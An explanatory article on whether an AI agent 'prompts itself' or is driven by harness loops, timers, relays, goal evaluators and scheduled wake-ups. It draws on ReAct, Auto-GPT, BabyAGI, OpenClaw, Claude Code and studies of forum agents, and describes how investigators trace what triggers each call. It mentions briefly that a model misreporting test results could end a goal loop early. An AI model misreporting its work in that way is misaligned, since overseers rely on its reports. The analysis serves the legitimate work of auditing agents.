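# How to tell whether an AI model is prompting itself or being run by an external schedule

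## What makes a model produce another turn

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a continuation of it. It runs only when another program calls it, which means sending it text and getting the continuation back. Chatbots, coding agents and the conversations that researchers stage between two copies of one model all consist of such calls. The ordinary software that connects these calls is called the harness. It builds the model's input, calls the model, runs any tools specified in the output and handles the results.

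People sometimes say that the model in such a system "prompted itself", meaning that it gave itself an instruction and carried on without anyone asking. Whether they are right depends largely on events outside the model: what triggered the next call, who or what wrote the instructions for it, and what determined that there would be a next call at all.

### One call

When someone types a question into a chat window, the harness assembles a context, which is all the text the model will have to work from in that call. The context is a list of messages, each labeled with a role. The system message contains standing instructions from whoever built the application, the user message contains the question, and assistant messages contain any earlier replies from the model.

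These roles are labels inside a single text. According to Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates*, every chat model continues a sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A template turns the list of messages into one sequence, with marker tokens that show where messages begin and end. The harness usually ends the sequence with a marker that opens an assistant message, so the model is likely to continue with a reply. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's question instead of answering it.

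The model then produces one token after another, computing each from the text so far, including the tokens it has just produced. Eventually it produces a token that means "stop here". Harmony, the prompt format that OpenAI documents for its gpt-oss models, has two such tokens, one for a finished answer and one for a request to run a tool. The surrounding program has to stop drawing tokens when either appears. It can also cut the output short at a length limit, even if the model hasn't finished. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the labels that its interface attaches to each reply to show whether it ended naturally, requested a tool or reached the length limit.

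Once a model finishes a reply, it produces nothing more until something calls it again. Anthropic's interface is stateless by default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, so the harness sends the whole conversation with each call. (A beta feature can hold the conversation on Anthropic's side for a few minutes, but the model still writes nothing until a new request arrives.) The model's apparent memory of its last reply is a copy that the harness sent back. Anthropic tells developers that they may write earlier assistant messages themselves, so the copy may not match what the model wrote.

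A turn is one call to the model and the output it returns, but some sources use the word differently. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent, uses "turn" for everything between a person's message and the agent's final answer, which could include hundreds of tool calls. A count of turns is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

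A line marked "user" in a transcript is good evidence that the harness put text in that slot, but weak evidence that a person typed it. In OpenAI's (2024) specification of how its models should behave, the application always sets the role, and the model generates the content and the end-of-turn signal. The user role is for whatever end users type, but developers can also use it for any other data they want the model to have. For example, Codex's harness inserts a user-role message describing the working directory and the shell before the person's first message, and inserts another if the directory changes.

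### From one call to a loop

An agent is a call inside a loop. In pseudocode:

```
messages = [("user", task)]
while True:
    reply = call_model(system, messages)
    messages.append(("assistant", reply))
    if asks_for_tool(reply):
        messages.append(("tool", run_tool(reply)))
    else:
        break
```

If the reply contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. If it contains none, the loop ends. Bolin describes the same cycle in Codex, which repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message for the user, returning control to them. A person triggers the first call, and tool results trigger all the later ones. The model still has real influence over how long the loop runs, since every tool request leads to another call.

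Now replace `break` with a different line:

```
        messages.append(("user", "Continue."))
```

When the model finishes an answer, the harness no longer hands control back to the user. It writes "Continue." in the user slot, and the model produces more text from a context that now includes its own answer and a request for more. Someone who saw only the replies would see the model move from topic to topic and would be right that nobody was typing, but a line of code triggered every one of those turns.

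Calling Claude a second time does not always produce more text, because the model may also need new input. Anthropic, which makes Claude, warns developers that it may return an empty response, two or three tokens long, if they send its completed reply back with nothing added. As a last resort, Anthropic suggests adding the message "Please continue", which the program in its sample code sends under the user label.

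Two lines in place of that one, leaving tools aside, turn the loop into a dialogue:

```
        messages = swap_user_and_assistant(messages)
        system = other(system)
```

The swap relabels the model's latest reply as a user message, and the next call produces a reply to it. The second line switches to the other participant's system prompt. The result reads as a conversation between two instances, though the harness may be calling a single set of model weights and swapping the labels each time. Neither instance arranged for the other to answer. The swap also gives the second instance the opening message, which a person wrote, under the assistant label, as if that instance had written it.

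### Where the loops came from

The modern agent loop owes much to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. They had a language model, PaLM-540B, interleave written thoughts with actions, such as a Wikipedia search, and with observations, meaning whatever the action returned. An action touches the outside world. A thought changes only the context. If *c*ₜ is the context at step *t* and *â*ₜ is a thought, the next context is

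*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ)

which is to say, the old text with the thought on the end. This is how a model's own words can steer its later output, and it involves no inner state that survives from one call to the next. The technique worked well. On ALFWorld, a text-based game, it beat methods that used imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points in success rate, with only one or two examples in the prompt.

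Yao and colleagues prompted the model to write thoughts by giving it worked examples from human annotators, six for a question-answering task and three for a fact-checking task. The model could end a question with a "finish" action, but in one variant, if it had not finished within seven steps on the first task or five on the second, the harness switched to a different method. They also found a common failure in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. A long run of turns on one theme can therefore be a fault of this kind and need not reflect a plan.

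Auto-GPT and BabyAGI made the loop widely known in the spring of 2023. Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that the developer Toran Bruce Richards uploaded Auto-GPT on 30 March. It chained calls to GPT-4 in a continuous loop, and the user paid for each call. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) describes Auto-GPT as one of the first examples of GPT-4 "running fully autonomously".

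*Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, shows that the text under "User:" just before the model's response reads "Determine which next command to use, and respond using the format specified above". The script sent this fixed line on every pass. By default, an early version of Auto-GPT paused after each response so that a person could approve the next command by typing "y", but in continuous mode it did not pause. The line in the user slot was the same in both modes, so a reader could not tell from the message history whether a person had approved a step or it had run unattended.

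BabyAGI divided the work differently. Nakajima (2023), in the README of *babyagi*, describes 105 lines of code that run an infinite loop. The script takes the first task from a list, has a model carry it out, stores the result, then has the model write new tasks and reorder the list in light of that result. A person supplies the objective and, optionally, the first task. From then on the model really does write instructions for its own later calls. But the script makes the calls, and none of Nakajima's steps gives the model a way to stop. In Codex it is nearly the reverse, since a person writes the instruction and the model's tool requests keep the loop going. "Autonomous" is a natural word for either system, which is one reason why it settles so little. (Nakajima's first version was also tamer than its reputation: according to Kahn it did not execute its responses, and other developers added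 that part.)

The persistent agents of 2025 and 2026 add timers, which can start a call when nobody is present, and memory files, which carry text from one session to another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes memory as a cycle in which the agent retrieves relevant notes before it responds and decides afterwards what to store. The model writes a memory command in its output, and the harness carries it out. In the guide's sample agent, the harness also stores important material automatically, so a note may be in the file because the model wrote a command to store it or because the harness applied a rule. Either way, the note has no effect on the model until a program loads it into a new context.

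Long sessions also make it harder to tell who wrote the model's input. When a Codex conversation exceeds a set length, the harness replaces it with something shorter. Bolin explains that in an early version, the replacement was a summary the model had written. This summary became the input for later turns, so the model was working partly from its own account of what the person had asked for.

### One transcript, four causes

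In an invented example, a model finishes summarising some notes and writes, "Next I will examine my own memory." The turn ends there with an ordinary end-of-turn token and no tool call, which would have kept the agent loop going. In the next output, the model opens its memory file and comments on what it finds. At least four sequences of events could have led to that output.

| Cause of the second call | What happened between the two outputs | What would have prevented the second turn |
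|---|---|---|
| A person | Someone read the first output and typed "continue" | The person leaving the desk |
| A timer | Thirty minutes passed, and the harness sent "continue", as it does every thirty minutes | Switching off the timer |
| A relay script | The harness passed the output to a second instance, which wrote "continue", and sent that back | A lower turn limit in the script |
| A wake-up the model set | Earlier in the session the model had used a scheduling tool to book a call, and the harness sent "continue" when it fell due | The model not booking the call |

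The model's words are the same in every row. If the transcript includes the other side of the exchange, it shows "continue" under the label "user" each time, because the harness assigns the label. A record of the tool call would identify the last case, but only if whoever prepared the transcript kept the tool calls.

The evidence that separates the four cases is in the harness's code, the scheduler's settings and any logs the system kept. Asking the model would not help much, because it computes its answer from the context. If the context contains only "continue", the model has no more information about why it carried on than a person reading the same text, though it may still give a confident explanation.

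A model prompts itself, in the useful sense, when its own earlier output serves as the instruction for a later turn. Knowing what caused the call doesn't settle whether this happened. The word "continue" doesn't mention memory, so the idea of looking there came from the model's previous sentence, or perhaps from a system prompt that had invited this sort of introspection. A person who types "continue" may therefore trigger a turn whose content the model had already set out. Similarly, when a model schedules its own wake-up, the instruction it receives may be one that a developer wrote months before.

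## A definition of self-prompting that can be checked

In the memory file example, the call and the idea of opening the file came from different places. "The model prompted itself" doesn't distinguish between them, so people can read the same log and disagree about whether the phrase fits. Checking the claim requires splitting it into questions that can be answered from the harness's code, configuration or logs.

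### Four questions about each turn

1. What triggered the call?
2. Who or what wrote the instruction?
3. Who or what decided that there would be another turn, and when?
4. What had the seed already asked for?

The trigger is the event that makes the harness call the model, such as a person's message, a timer, a tool result or another agent's message. It is always outside the model, even when the model scheduled the call itself.

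The instruction is the text that tells the model what to do in that turn. It doesn't have to be in the user message, and it can have more than one author. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running persistent agents, has a heartbeat, a timer that wakes an agent at set intervals with a standing instruction. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the usual default interval is 30 minutes, and the default text tells the model to read the file HEARTBEAT.md and follow it. The harness sends that text as a user message. A developer wrote the text, but the tasks come from whoever wrote the file, which could be the agent's owner or the model.

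Continuation is the decision about whether and when there will be another turn. *The Coming Loop*, a developer's essay about coding agents, describes harnesses that check whether the model is really finished when it stops. If it isn't, the harness may inject another message or start a new session with a modified context.

The seed is the text present at the start, including the system prompt and configuration files. People who use a product rarely see all of it. For example, when a person types only `/loop` in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude works from a built-in maintenance prompt, according to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*. Claude continues unfinished work, tends to the current pull request (a proposed change to the code) and, when nothing else is pending, runs cleanup passes such as bug hunts. The built-in prompt requests these bug hunts, though someone who saw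 Claude begin one overnight might think it was acting on its own initiative.

The answers can change within a session, so the questions apply to each turn separately. When a person gives `/loop` a prompt but no interval, Claude can schedule its next wake-up or end the loop. If it does neither, the software schedules one fallback wake-up about 20 minutes later. The model may therefore schedule nine wake-ups in a row and the software the tenth.

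### The working definition

A turn is self-prompted when its instruction is the model's own earlier output and the harness did not fix the content of that output. It is autonomously self-prompted if the model also chose to continue when it could have stopped, no person asked for the behaviour, and no seed included a request for it.

A little notation makes the conditions easier to test. Let *m*ₜ be everything the model has written up to turn *t*, *h* the harness's fixed text and rules, *s* the seed, and *p*ₜ whatever people or other outside sources have added. The next instruction is then

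*i*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*h*, *s*, *p*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

and whether the harness makes another call (1) or not (0) is

*r*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*h*, *s*, *p*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

Self-prompting requires *f* to depend on *m*ₜ, so that a different earlier output would have produced a different instruction. Autonomous self-prompting also requires *g* to depend on *m*ₜ, so that the model could have ended the run through its output.

All earlier text in the context has some influence on what a model writes next, so influence alone doesn't show that the model is prompting itself. The text must work as an instruction, which means it specifies what to do. In the memory example, an investigator could test this by replacing the sentence "Next I will examine my own memory" with "Next I will check the dates in the notes" and running the second turn again. If the model now checks the dates, the sentence was working as an instruction. If it opens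 the memory file anyway, the direction came from somewhere else, perhaps the system prompt.

The condition about fixed content deals with a trivial case, in which the model produces its next prompt but a developer chose the wording. For example, a system prompt might require every reply to end with the word "Continue." and a script might send that last line back as the next user message.

"Chose" here describes observable behaviour and implies nothing about inner states, which is how *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents built on OpenClaw, uses phrases like "the agent decided". A model chose to continue if the harness offered a way to stop, the context described that option, and the model's output led to another turn instead. An action is better evidence of this than an omission. When Claude schedules its own wake-up, the log contains a tool call. A fixed-interval loop in Claude Code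 runs until someone cancels it or seven days pass. Claude has a tool for deleting scheduled tasks, so in principle it could end such a loop, but if it never mentions the schedule, there is little reason to say that it chose to go on.

Neither definition mentions the trigger. The trigger is still worth asking about, because a person's message may carry a new instruction and because finding out who set a timer usually reveals who controls whether the model continues.

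Self-prompting is common under this definition. A ReAct-style agent that writes "I should search for the author's birthplace next" and does so on the following turn meets it. The person set the overall task but the model chose the step, so a useful claim has to name the behaviour that the model prompted, as in "the model prompted itself to examine its memory". "The session was autonomous" is too vague to check in this way.

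### Eight arrangements

| Arrangement | Trigger | Author of the instruction | Continuation | Request in the seed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person types "continue" | The person's message | The model, if its last reply named a next step; otherwise the person or the seed | The person | Varies | Self-prompting possible, never autonomous |
| A loop sends one fixed task, such as "check the deployment" | A script or timer | Whoever wrote the task | The script or timer | Yes, the task itself | Neither |
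| A fixed timer, with a to-do file that the model writes | The timer | A developer for the standing text, the model for the tasks | The timer, though some harnesses skip the call if the file is empty | Usually a request to keep or follow the file | Self-prompting, not normally autonomous |
| A relay between two instances | The other instance's finished reply, which a script passes on | The other instance | The script | An opening message and system prompts | One instance prompts the other; not autonomous |
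| One agent writes prompts for sub-agents | The lead agent's tool call | The lead agent | The lead agent, for the launch | A person's goal, sometimes a request to delegate | One instance prompts others |
| A self-paced loop on a person's prompt | A wake-up the model booked | The person | The model | Yes, the person's prompt | Neither, though the model controls the pace |
| A wake-up the model books, with a prompt it also writes | A scheduler, at the time the model set | The model | The model | Varies | Self-prompting; autonomous if nobody asked for the behaviour |
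| A user message that the model writes inside its own reply and then answers | No new call | The model | None, because the reply is still one turn | Usually none | Neither, because there is no later turn |

A wake-up that runs a prompt the model wrote is the clearest candidate for autonomous self-prompting, and current tools allow it. Claude Code's tool for creating scheduled tasks takes a time and the text of the prompt to run. In Anthropic's examples, however, Claude uses the tool because a person has asked for a reminder or a recurring check, so an investigator would still have to show that nobody had requested the behaviour.

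### Hard cases

To-do files are hard to classify because a person can ask the model to write in one without saying what to write. OpenClaw's documentation says the agent can update HEARTBEAT.md if its owner asks it to, and suggests a line for the heartbeat prompt that invites the agent to replace a stale checklist with a better one. If an agent with that line adds "review my own past answers" to its list and does the review at the next heartbeat, that turn is self-prompted, because the seed was a request for a better checklist and the model came up with the item. Whether the agent chose to continue is harder to judge. OpenClaw skips a heartbeat when the file has no real content, so the agent could have prevented the next call by clearing its list. But unless its context described that way of stopping, it didn't choose to continue in the sense used here, and the turn isn't autonomous.

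The default heartbeat text also includes an instruction not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats. This discourages self-prompting through the conversation history and leaves the file as the main route. Emptying the file stops the heartbeat, but if the file is deleted, OpenClaw still calls the model, which then has no checklist and must choose what to do. Its choice may be surprising, but it isn't self-prompted unless one of the model's earlier outputs pointed to it.

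By default, a model should count as prompting itself only if its output returns to the context or memory of the instance that wrote it. Shared weights are not enough, because two instances can have the same weights but separate contexts. Otherwise, every conversation between two copies of Claude would count as Claude prompting itself, even if a developer's script relayed the messages. Under this definition, a lead agent that writes a task for a sub-agent is prompting another instance. Often someone has also asked the lead agent to delegate. Osmani (2026) notes in *Loop Engineering* that OpenAI's Codex launches sub-agents only when the user asks for them.

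The term "self-paced" can mislead. In Claude Code's version, Claude picks each delay, from one minute to one hour, and the software prints the delay with Claude's reason for it. Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)* uses the same term for the Hermes agent, but there a rule sets the delay. By default, the loop starts at one minute and doubles the wait while the replies stay the same, up to 15 minutes, then drops back to one minute as soon as a reply differs. A reworded reply would therefore bring the next call forward, but the model doesn't set the interval. The model can affect when the loop ends, because the agent can decide that it's done. Self-prompting therefore requires more than *g* depending on the model's output. The output has to affect *g* through a control that the context describes to the model.

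If the harness fails to cut off the output at the end of an answer, the model may also write a message labelled as the user's and then reply to it. This happens within one call, so it doesn't count as self-prompting under this definition. If the harness splits off the invented message and sends it back in a new call, the new turn is self-prompted, but the harness determines whether the run continues.

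### How other writers use the words

Much of the disagreement over "autonomous" and "unprompted" comes from writers who have asked one of the four questions and left out the rest.

Many definitions of autonomy are about whether an agent needs a person's permission to continue. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, defines an autonomous agent as one that pursues goals a user specifies and can act without a person approving each step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly places an agent that often pauses for approval at the low end of autonomy. By these definitions, an agent that carries out a fixed task on a fixed timer could count as highly autonomous.

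*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) rates AI systems mainly by what triggers them. Scheduled tasks are at level 2, while level 4 requires "spontaneous, unprompted outputs derived from internal state rather than external triggers". *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) similarly distinguishes initiative that comes from internal stimuli from initiative that depends on outside messages, other agents or the infrastructure. If the level 4 requirement is taken literally, a language model in an ordinary harness can never meet it, because a program triggers every call. If "internal state" includes a memory file, an agent that wakes on a timer and acts on its own notes looks like level 2 by its trigger and level 4 by the source of its ideas, and a single rating can't record both.

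*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study of a forum for AI agents, uses timing as a proxy for what triggers each post. It counts an agent as "autonomous" if it posts at the regular intervals a heartbeat would produce, with no sign of a person prompting it at odd moments. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) covers the same forum and describes its agents as "not fully autonomous" because people write the files that set their personalities and posting rules. It calls this "delegated agency". The two descriptions are compatible, since Li's is about what triggers each post and 10a Labs' is about the human-written seed.

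*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) uses "unprompted" in a narrower sense, to mean that the agents had no external task. They still had a system prompt, which required all activity to originate from them.

Software developers tend to think of self-prompting in terms of who writes the prompt. Jacobs, in *Meet "loop engineering"*, quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying "I don't write the prompt anymore. Claude writes the prompt". In loop engineering, this can be accurate for each individual prompt, but the person still sets the goal and builds the loop. Osmani makes much the same point about his morning routine for a code repository. He designed the routine once and doesn't prompt its steps.

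A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, an agent might wake every four hours, post to the forum and follow a checklist that its owner wrote. It is autonomous by Li's measure and needs no approval for each step. But it isn't unprompted in Szeider's sense, because it has a task, and it isn't self-prompting, because a person wrote its instructions.

Szeider's own agents were self-prompting, because each cycle's final response became input to the next. They did not meet the definition of autonomous, both because every run lasted exactly ten cycles and because the system prompt had asked for self-directed activity.

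An agent that picks its own waiting times could fail Li's test while having more control over its schedule than either of these. If it waited two minutes during a busy thread and an hour afterwards, its posts would be irregularly spaced and might look like a person's.

### If every call has an outside cause

A sceptic could say that self-prompting is no different from running on an external schedule, because something outside the model causes every call. On this view, the model never starts anything, and what we call self-prompting is just a script calling the model.

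Something outside the model triggers each call, but it need not be the source of the instruction. Suppose two systems use the same thirty-minute timer. System A sends "check the deployment". System B sends "do the next item in your to-do file", and the model wrote that file. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what the next instruction would have been if one element had been different.

| What differs | Next instruction in A | Next instruction in B |
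|---|---|---|
| A person presses a button and the timer plays no part | The same | The same |
| The model's earlier output was different | The same | A different task |
| The developer wrote a different standing message | A different task | Depends on whether the new message still points to the file |

The trigger is external in both systems, but only B's instruction depends on what the model wrote earlier. Calling a system self-prompting means only that it has this dependence.

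The same question applies to continuation. If one of Szeider's agents had announced in its fourth cycle that it was finished, the fifth call would still have happened. In a loop that the model can end, its decision to stop would have prevented that call.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) also treats autonomy as compatible with outside input, such as a goal from a user or a signal from the platform, as long as the agents remain "the primary locus of decision-making". That seems right as a general idea, but "primary" is a matter of degree, so people could argue about whether any given system qualifies. It is usually easier to settle the narrower question of whether one particular instruction would have changed.

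Testing whether an instruction depends on the model's earlier output can take many runs. A model may produce different text from identical input, so one rerun that turns out differently proves very little, and an investigator has to compare many runs where that output was changed with many where it wasn't. If the code inserts the same complete task on every pass, reading the code is enough to show that the instruction doesn't depend on the model's output.

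### If the seed and training explain everything

The sceptic can trace the output that served as an instruction further back, through earlier contexts, to the seed and the weights that training produced. On this view the model has authored nothing, because the seed and the training account for every output in the chain.

For the seed, this is a factual question, and the sceptic will often be right. *Agents of Chaos* found that its agents rarely used their heartbeats and scheduled jobs to act independently, and tended to ask for detailed instructions even when an operator had told them to act autonomously. Scheduled tasks often failed to fire, which may be part of the reason, but after fixing the setup the researchers still saw no independent action without explicit instructions. So when a similar agent seems to act on its own, its instruction files are the obvious place to look for a request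 to do so. If they contain one, the agent wasn't prompting itself autonomously, though the model may still have written the instruction for that turn.

A system prompt that invites an agent to explore whatever it likes explains why the agent took up some activity, but it may not explain which one. Szeider gave six models the same prompt, and several settled into quite different kinds of activity. Because the prompt was the same, most of that difference presumably came from the models. It could therefore be true that such an agent chose its subject, but "it acted without a task" would be a poor description, because the prompt asked it to act.

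An instruction can count as the model's own even though training influenced it. A model's output depends on its weights, its context and some randomness in choosing tokens, and training produced the weights. If training's influence disqualified an instruction, no model's output could qualify, and the term "self-prompting" would be useless for telling systems apart.

The objection is partly right, because self-prompting gives no reason to think that a behaviour arose independently of human writing, expresses a wish or shows awareness. Szeider says that training on human-written text is the most plausible explanation for what his agents did, and he does not claim that they are self-aware. The objection doesn't change the narrower fact that, in a particular run, the next task came from a sentence that the model had produced and that no person or file had supplied.

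*Agents of Chaos* distinguishes the owner's influence on an agent, through instruction files, tool permissions and deployment settings, from the model provider's influence, through training and system-level constraints. If a line in the owner's file asks for the behaviour, the owner can delete the line. If the model produces the behaviour without such a line, the owner must add a prohibition, restrict the tools or use a different model.

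Training leaves one gap in the definition. A provider might have rewarded a model specifically for booking follow-up work or for looking through its memory when idle. Somebody would then have asked for the behaviour, although no request appears in any text the model receives. Outsiders can seldom rule this out, so the defensible wording is "no request in the seed", together with a list of what the investigator read: the system prompt, the configuration files and the tool descriptions, which can contain requests.

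## Finding what calls the model: timers, goal loops and wake-ups the model sets

To find out what called a model, an investigator has to read the harness's code and configuration and list every path that can end in a call. Instruction files and tool descriptions only show what someone asked the model to do. It's best to list the paths before reading the transcript, because a transcript usually suggests one explanation, and the investigator may be tempted to stop looking.

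### Searching from the outside in

The search can start with whatever keeps the harness running and work inwards to the model's own tools.

1. Look at the process supervisor, the program that starts the harness and restarts it after a crash (systemd on many Linux machines). Its history shows when the harness was running, which can rule a timer out. Claude Code's session timers, for example, fire only while the program is running and idle, according to Anthropic. Moving a session to the background keeps them going without a terminal, so a closed window doesn't show that they stopped.
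2. Read every cron table. Cron is the standard Unix scheduler, and its table pairs commands with times. Many harnesses also have their own scheduler. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, OpenClaw's runs inside the Gateway, its background process, and keeps jobs in a database. The configuration also names a file, `jobs.json`, but the live jobs aren't in it. Claude Code has session, desktop and cloud tasks, and the cloud tasks run even when the person's computer is off.
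3. List webhooks and other events. A webhook is a web address that lets an outside service start something. A request to one of OpenClaw's can include a message for the agent, so the outside service may write the instruction as well as trigger the call. An incoming email can start a turn too, as can the end of a command that the scheduler is watching.
4. Read the retry logic. By default, OpenClaw retries a one-off job up to three times after a temporary error, waiting 30 seconds, then one minute, then five. If a job in its own session returns only a status update such as "on it", OpenClaw may prompt the model once more for the real result. A burst of calls may therefore be one job that keeps failing.
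5. Check for goal conditions and for hooks, which are scripts or prompts that the harness runs at fixed points. In Claude Code, a Stop hook runs when a turn ends and can start another. It sits in a settings file and applies to every session in its scope, so the person who opened the session may not know about it.
6. List the tools that create future calls. Anthropic's *Tools reference* includes several for Claude Code. ScheduleWakeup and CronCreate set timers, RemoteTrigger creates cloud routines, Monitor feeds a background script's output back to Claude, and SendMessage reaches other agents and sessions. With Docker's *Scheduler Tool*, an agent registers an instruction and the harness delivers it back when it falls due. OpenClaw also has an opt-in feature that infers follow-ups from ordinary conversation, so a check-in may arrive that nobody explicitly requested.
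7. Ask which people have access. Anyone who can use OpenClaw's command line can run a scheduled job immediately or trigger a heartbeat, and anyone with the webhook token can send the agent a message.

For each path, the investigator notes the trigger, the source of the text and what ends the run. They can then use the logs to identify which path started a particular run. Switching off a scheduler is a quick way to test whether the list of paths is complete. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON=1` disables Claude Code's session scheduler, so any turn that still arrives must have come from another path.

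An empty table is weak evidence that there was no timer, because OpenClaw and Claude Code both delete one-off jobs after they run. Claude Code also deletes recurring session tasks after seven days.

The software version matters too, because schedulers change quickly. Claude Code's idle check-ins, described below, had no limit until version 2.1.246, which capped them at three. Someone using the current documentation to explain an older session could wrongly rule out a check-in as the cause of a fourth wake-up.

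### Who decides what in three designs

The table compares a heartbeat-style timer, a goal loop and the two forms of Claude Code's `/loop`. The heartbeat column describes a study covered in the next subsection.

| Decision | Timer and checklist | Goal loop | `/loop` with an interval | `/loop` without an interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the next turn starts | The timer | Usually the harness, as soon as the last turn ends | The timer | The model, or the harness if the model makes no choice |
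| What the instruction is | The researchers' directive and checklist | A person's condition, then an evaluator's comments | A person's prompt | A person's prompt, or a built-in one |
| Whether there is another turn | The researchers | The evaluator | The person, until the task expires | The model, unless the person cancels |
| What to do within the turn | The model, within seven set steps | The model, working towards the condition | The model, within the prompt | The model, within the prompt |

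The model makes some decisions in every column. Only in the last does it normally make the decisions about timing and continuation.

### OpenClaw: a timer and a checklist

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. Every 20 minutes, a cron job sent each agent a short directive such as "Check your Moltbook heartbeat and engage with the platform." The agent then read HEARTBEAT.md, which was the same for all thirteen. The file set out seven steps:

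1. Check notifications and reply to comments.
2. Read the newest posts and find three of interest.
3. Comment on posts.
4. Upvote anything interesting.
5. Follow agents whose content it had upvoted several times.
6. Write a post, "if inspired".
7. Save the time of the check to a memory file.

The model chose the three posts, wrote the comments and decided whether it had anything to post. It didn't choose to visit the forum, and the next call would have come even if it had finished early or found nothing interesting.

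The word "heartbeat" can mislead here because these directives came from cron jobs, and OpenClaw has a separate built-in heartbeat. That heartbeat is on by default, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. An installation can have both timers pointing the agent to the same file, and an investigator who found one might not look for the other. The timers can also affect each other's timing, because OpenClaw postpones a heartbeat while cron work is active or queued.

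A 20-minute timer would fire 504 times in a week, but each agent had only about 400 sessions. When server limits or rate limits interrupted a session, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a faster or slower pace than usual. A person therefore triggered some of the sessions. Wilson and colleagues disclose this, but from the cron table alone, the experiment would appear to have run entirely on a timer.

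The study mainly tested which configuration files shape behaviour. A control agent used OpenClaw's default settings apart from the shared checklist. Four other agents had different versions of SOUL.md, the personality file, another four ran on different models, and another four had different operating rules in AGENTS.md. The personality file had the largest effect. An agent called Oracle, whose file included an instruction to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph, averaged 9 words per post or comment, while one called Explainer averaged 261. Averages ranged from 96 to 216 words across the four models and from 66 to 93 across the four sets of rules. The control averaged 92.

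Each configuration ran on only one agent, so the smaller differences could be chance. The gap between Oracle and Explainer is probably too large to be chance, and its direction matches the instructions in their files. If an agent on a timer shows a striking personality, its SOUL.md is a good place to look for the reason.

Two of the rule files gave the agents "FULL autonomy" and included an instruction not to wait for human input, while the other two included an instruction to hold back when uncertain. All four agents had the same timer and checklist, so "autonomy" in this experiment referred to how freely an agent should engage once called. An investigator who found that phrase in a configuration file could not tell from it what triggered the calls.

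The default AGENTS.md, which all thirteen agents had in some form, has a section headed "Heartbeats - Be Proactive!" that lists work the agent can do without asking, including reading and organising its memory files. Every few days, the agent is supposed to use a heartbeat to go through recent notes and update its long-term memory. If an OpenClaw agent with this file suddenly announces that it will examine its own memory, like the model in the earlier example, it may be following the template.

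The same template gives the agent standing permission to edit HEARTBEAT.md. The file can list tasks, each with its own prompt and interval, and OpenClaw skips the heartbeat when none is due. An agent that edits the list could therefore influence both when it is next called and what it is told to do, though the underlying timer limits how often it can be called. The investigator needs the file's history because the current text may not be what the owner installed.

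### Goal loops and loop engineering

In a goal loop, a person sets a condition and the harness keeps prompting the model until the condition holds. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* gives the example `/goal all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean` (linting automatically checks code for errors). The command immediately starts a turn with the condition as the instruction. When Claude ends its turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation to a second model, which on Anthropic's own service is by default Haiku, a smaller Claude model. This evaluator returns a verdict of met, not yet met or impossible, with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude gets another turn with the reason as guidance.

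A long goal run is therefore poor evidence that Claude chose to keep going. Claude ended each turn, and the evaluator started the next one. The evaluator also wrote the guidance for the next turn, based on Claude's earlier output, so by the definition used here, one instance is prompting another.

Claude still affects when the loop ends. The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it relies on what Claude has put in the conversation. If Claude runs the tests and they pass, the evaluator can read the result and end the loop, but it might end the loop too early if Claude reported a result wrongly. A limit such as "or stop after 20 turns" is also part of the condition that the evaluator judges from the conversation, so an investigator shouldn't assume that a counter in the code enforced it.

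Anthropic describes other triggers for some turns in a goal loop. When a background task finishes, Claude Code delivers the result as a new turn. If background work delays the goal for 30 minutes, Claude Code is due to start a check-in, which asks Claude to look at the running tasks. The next check-in is due an hour later, and later ones are due every two hours. In an interactive session, Claude Code can start up to three check-ins while the session is idle, before it waits for a person's next prompt. Recent versions also retry automatically, up to three times, after a temporary failure such as a dropped connection. A turn at 3 a.m. that begins with Claude inspecting its own processes could easily be one of these check-ins.

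Developers widely discussed loops of this kind in June 2026 under the name "loop engineering". Osmani quotes Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, as saying that people should be "designing loops that prompt your agents" instead of prompting the agents directly. Osmani also quotes Boris Cherny as saying, "I have loops running that prompt Claude and figuring out what to do."

Cherny also said, as quoted earlier, that Claude writes the prompt. Both remarks could be true if a loop asks Claude for the next task and then sends the answer back to Claude. They could also both be true if the loop sends some prompts that Cherny wrote months ago and others that Claude wrote yesterday. Cherny and Steinberger both describe what people no longer do, so to find out who wrote the instruction for a particular turn, one would have to read the loop.

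De Oliveira and Segner (2026), in *Getting started with loops*, give a more useful breakdown from the Claude Code team. They sort loops by what triggers them and what stops them. The person hands over the stop condition in a goal loop, the trigger in a timed loop, and the prompt in a "proactive" loop. But their example of a proactive loop begins with a person's instruction to check a channel for bug reports every hour. Handing over the prompt therefore seems to mean that nobody has to type it each time, not that the model came up with the task.

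### Claude Code's `/loop`

The command `/loop 5m check the deploy` runs the same prompt every five minutes. Without the interval, `/loop check the deploy` lets Claude choose how long to wait between runs. The interval is the only visible difference, so an investigator needs the exact wording of the opening command.

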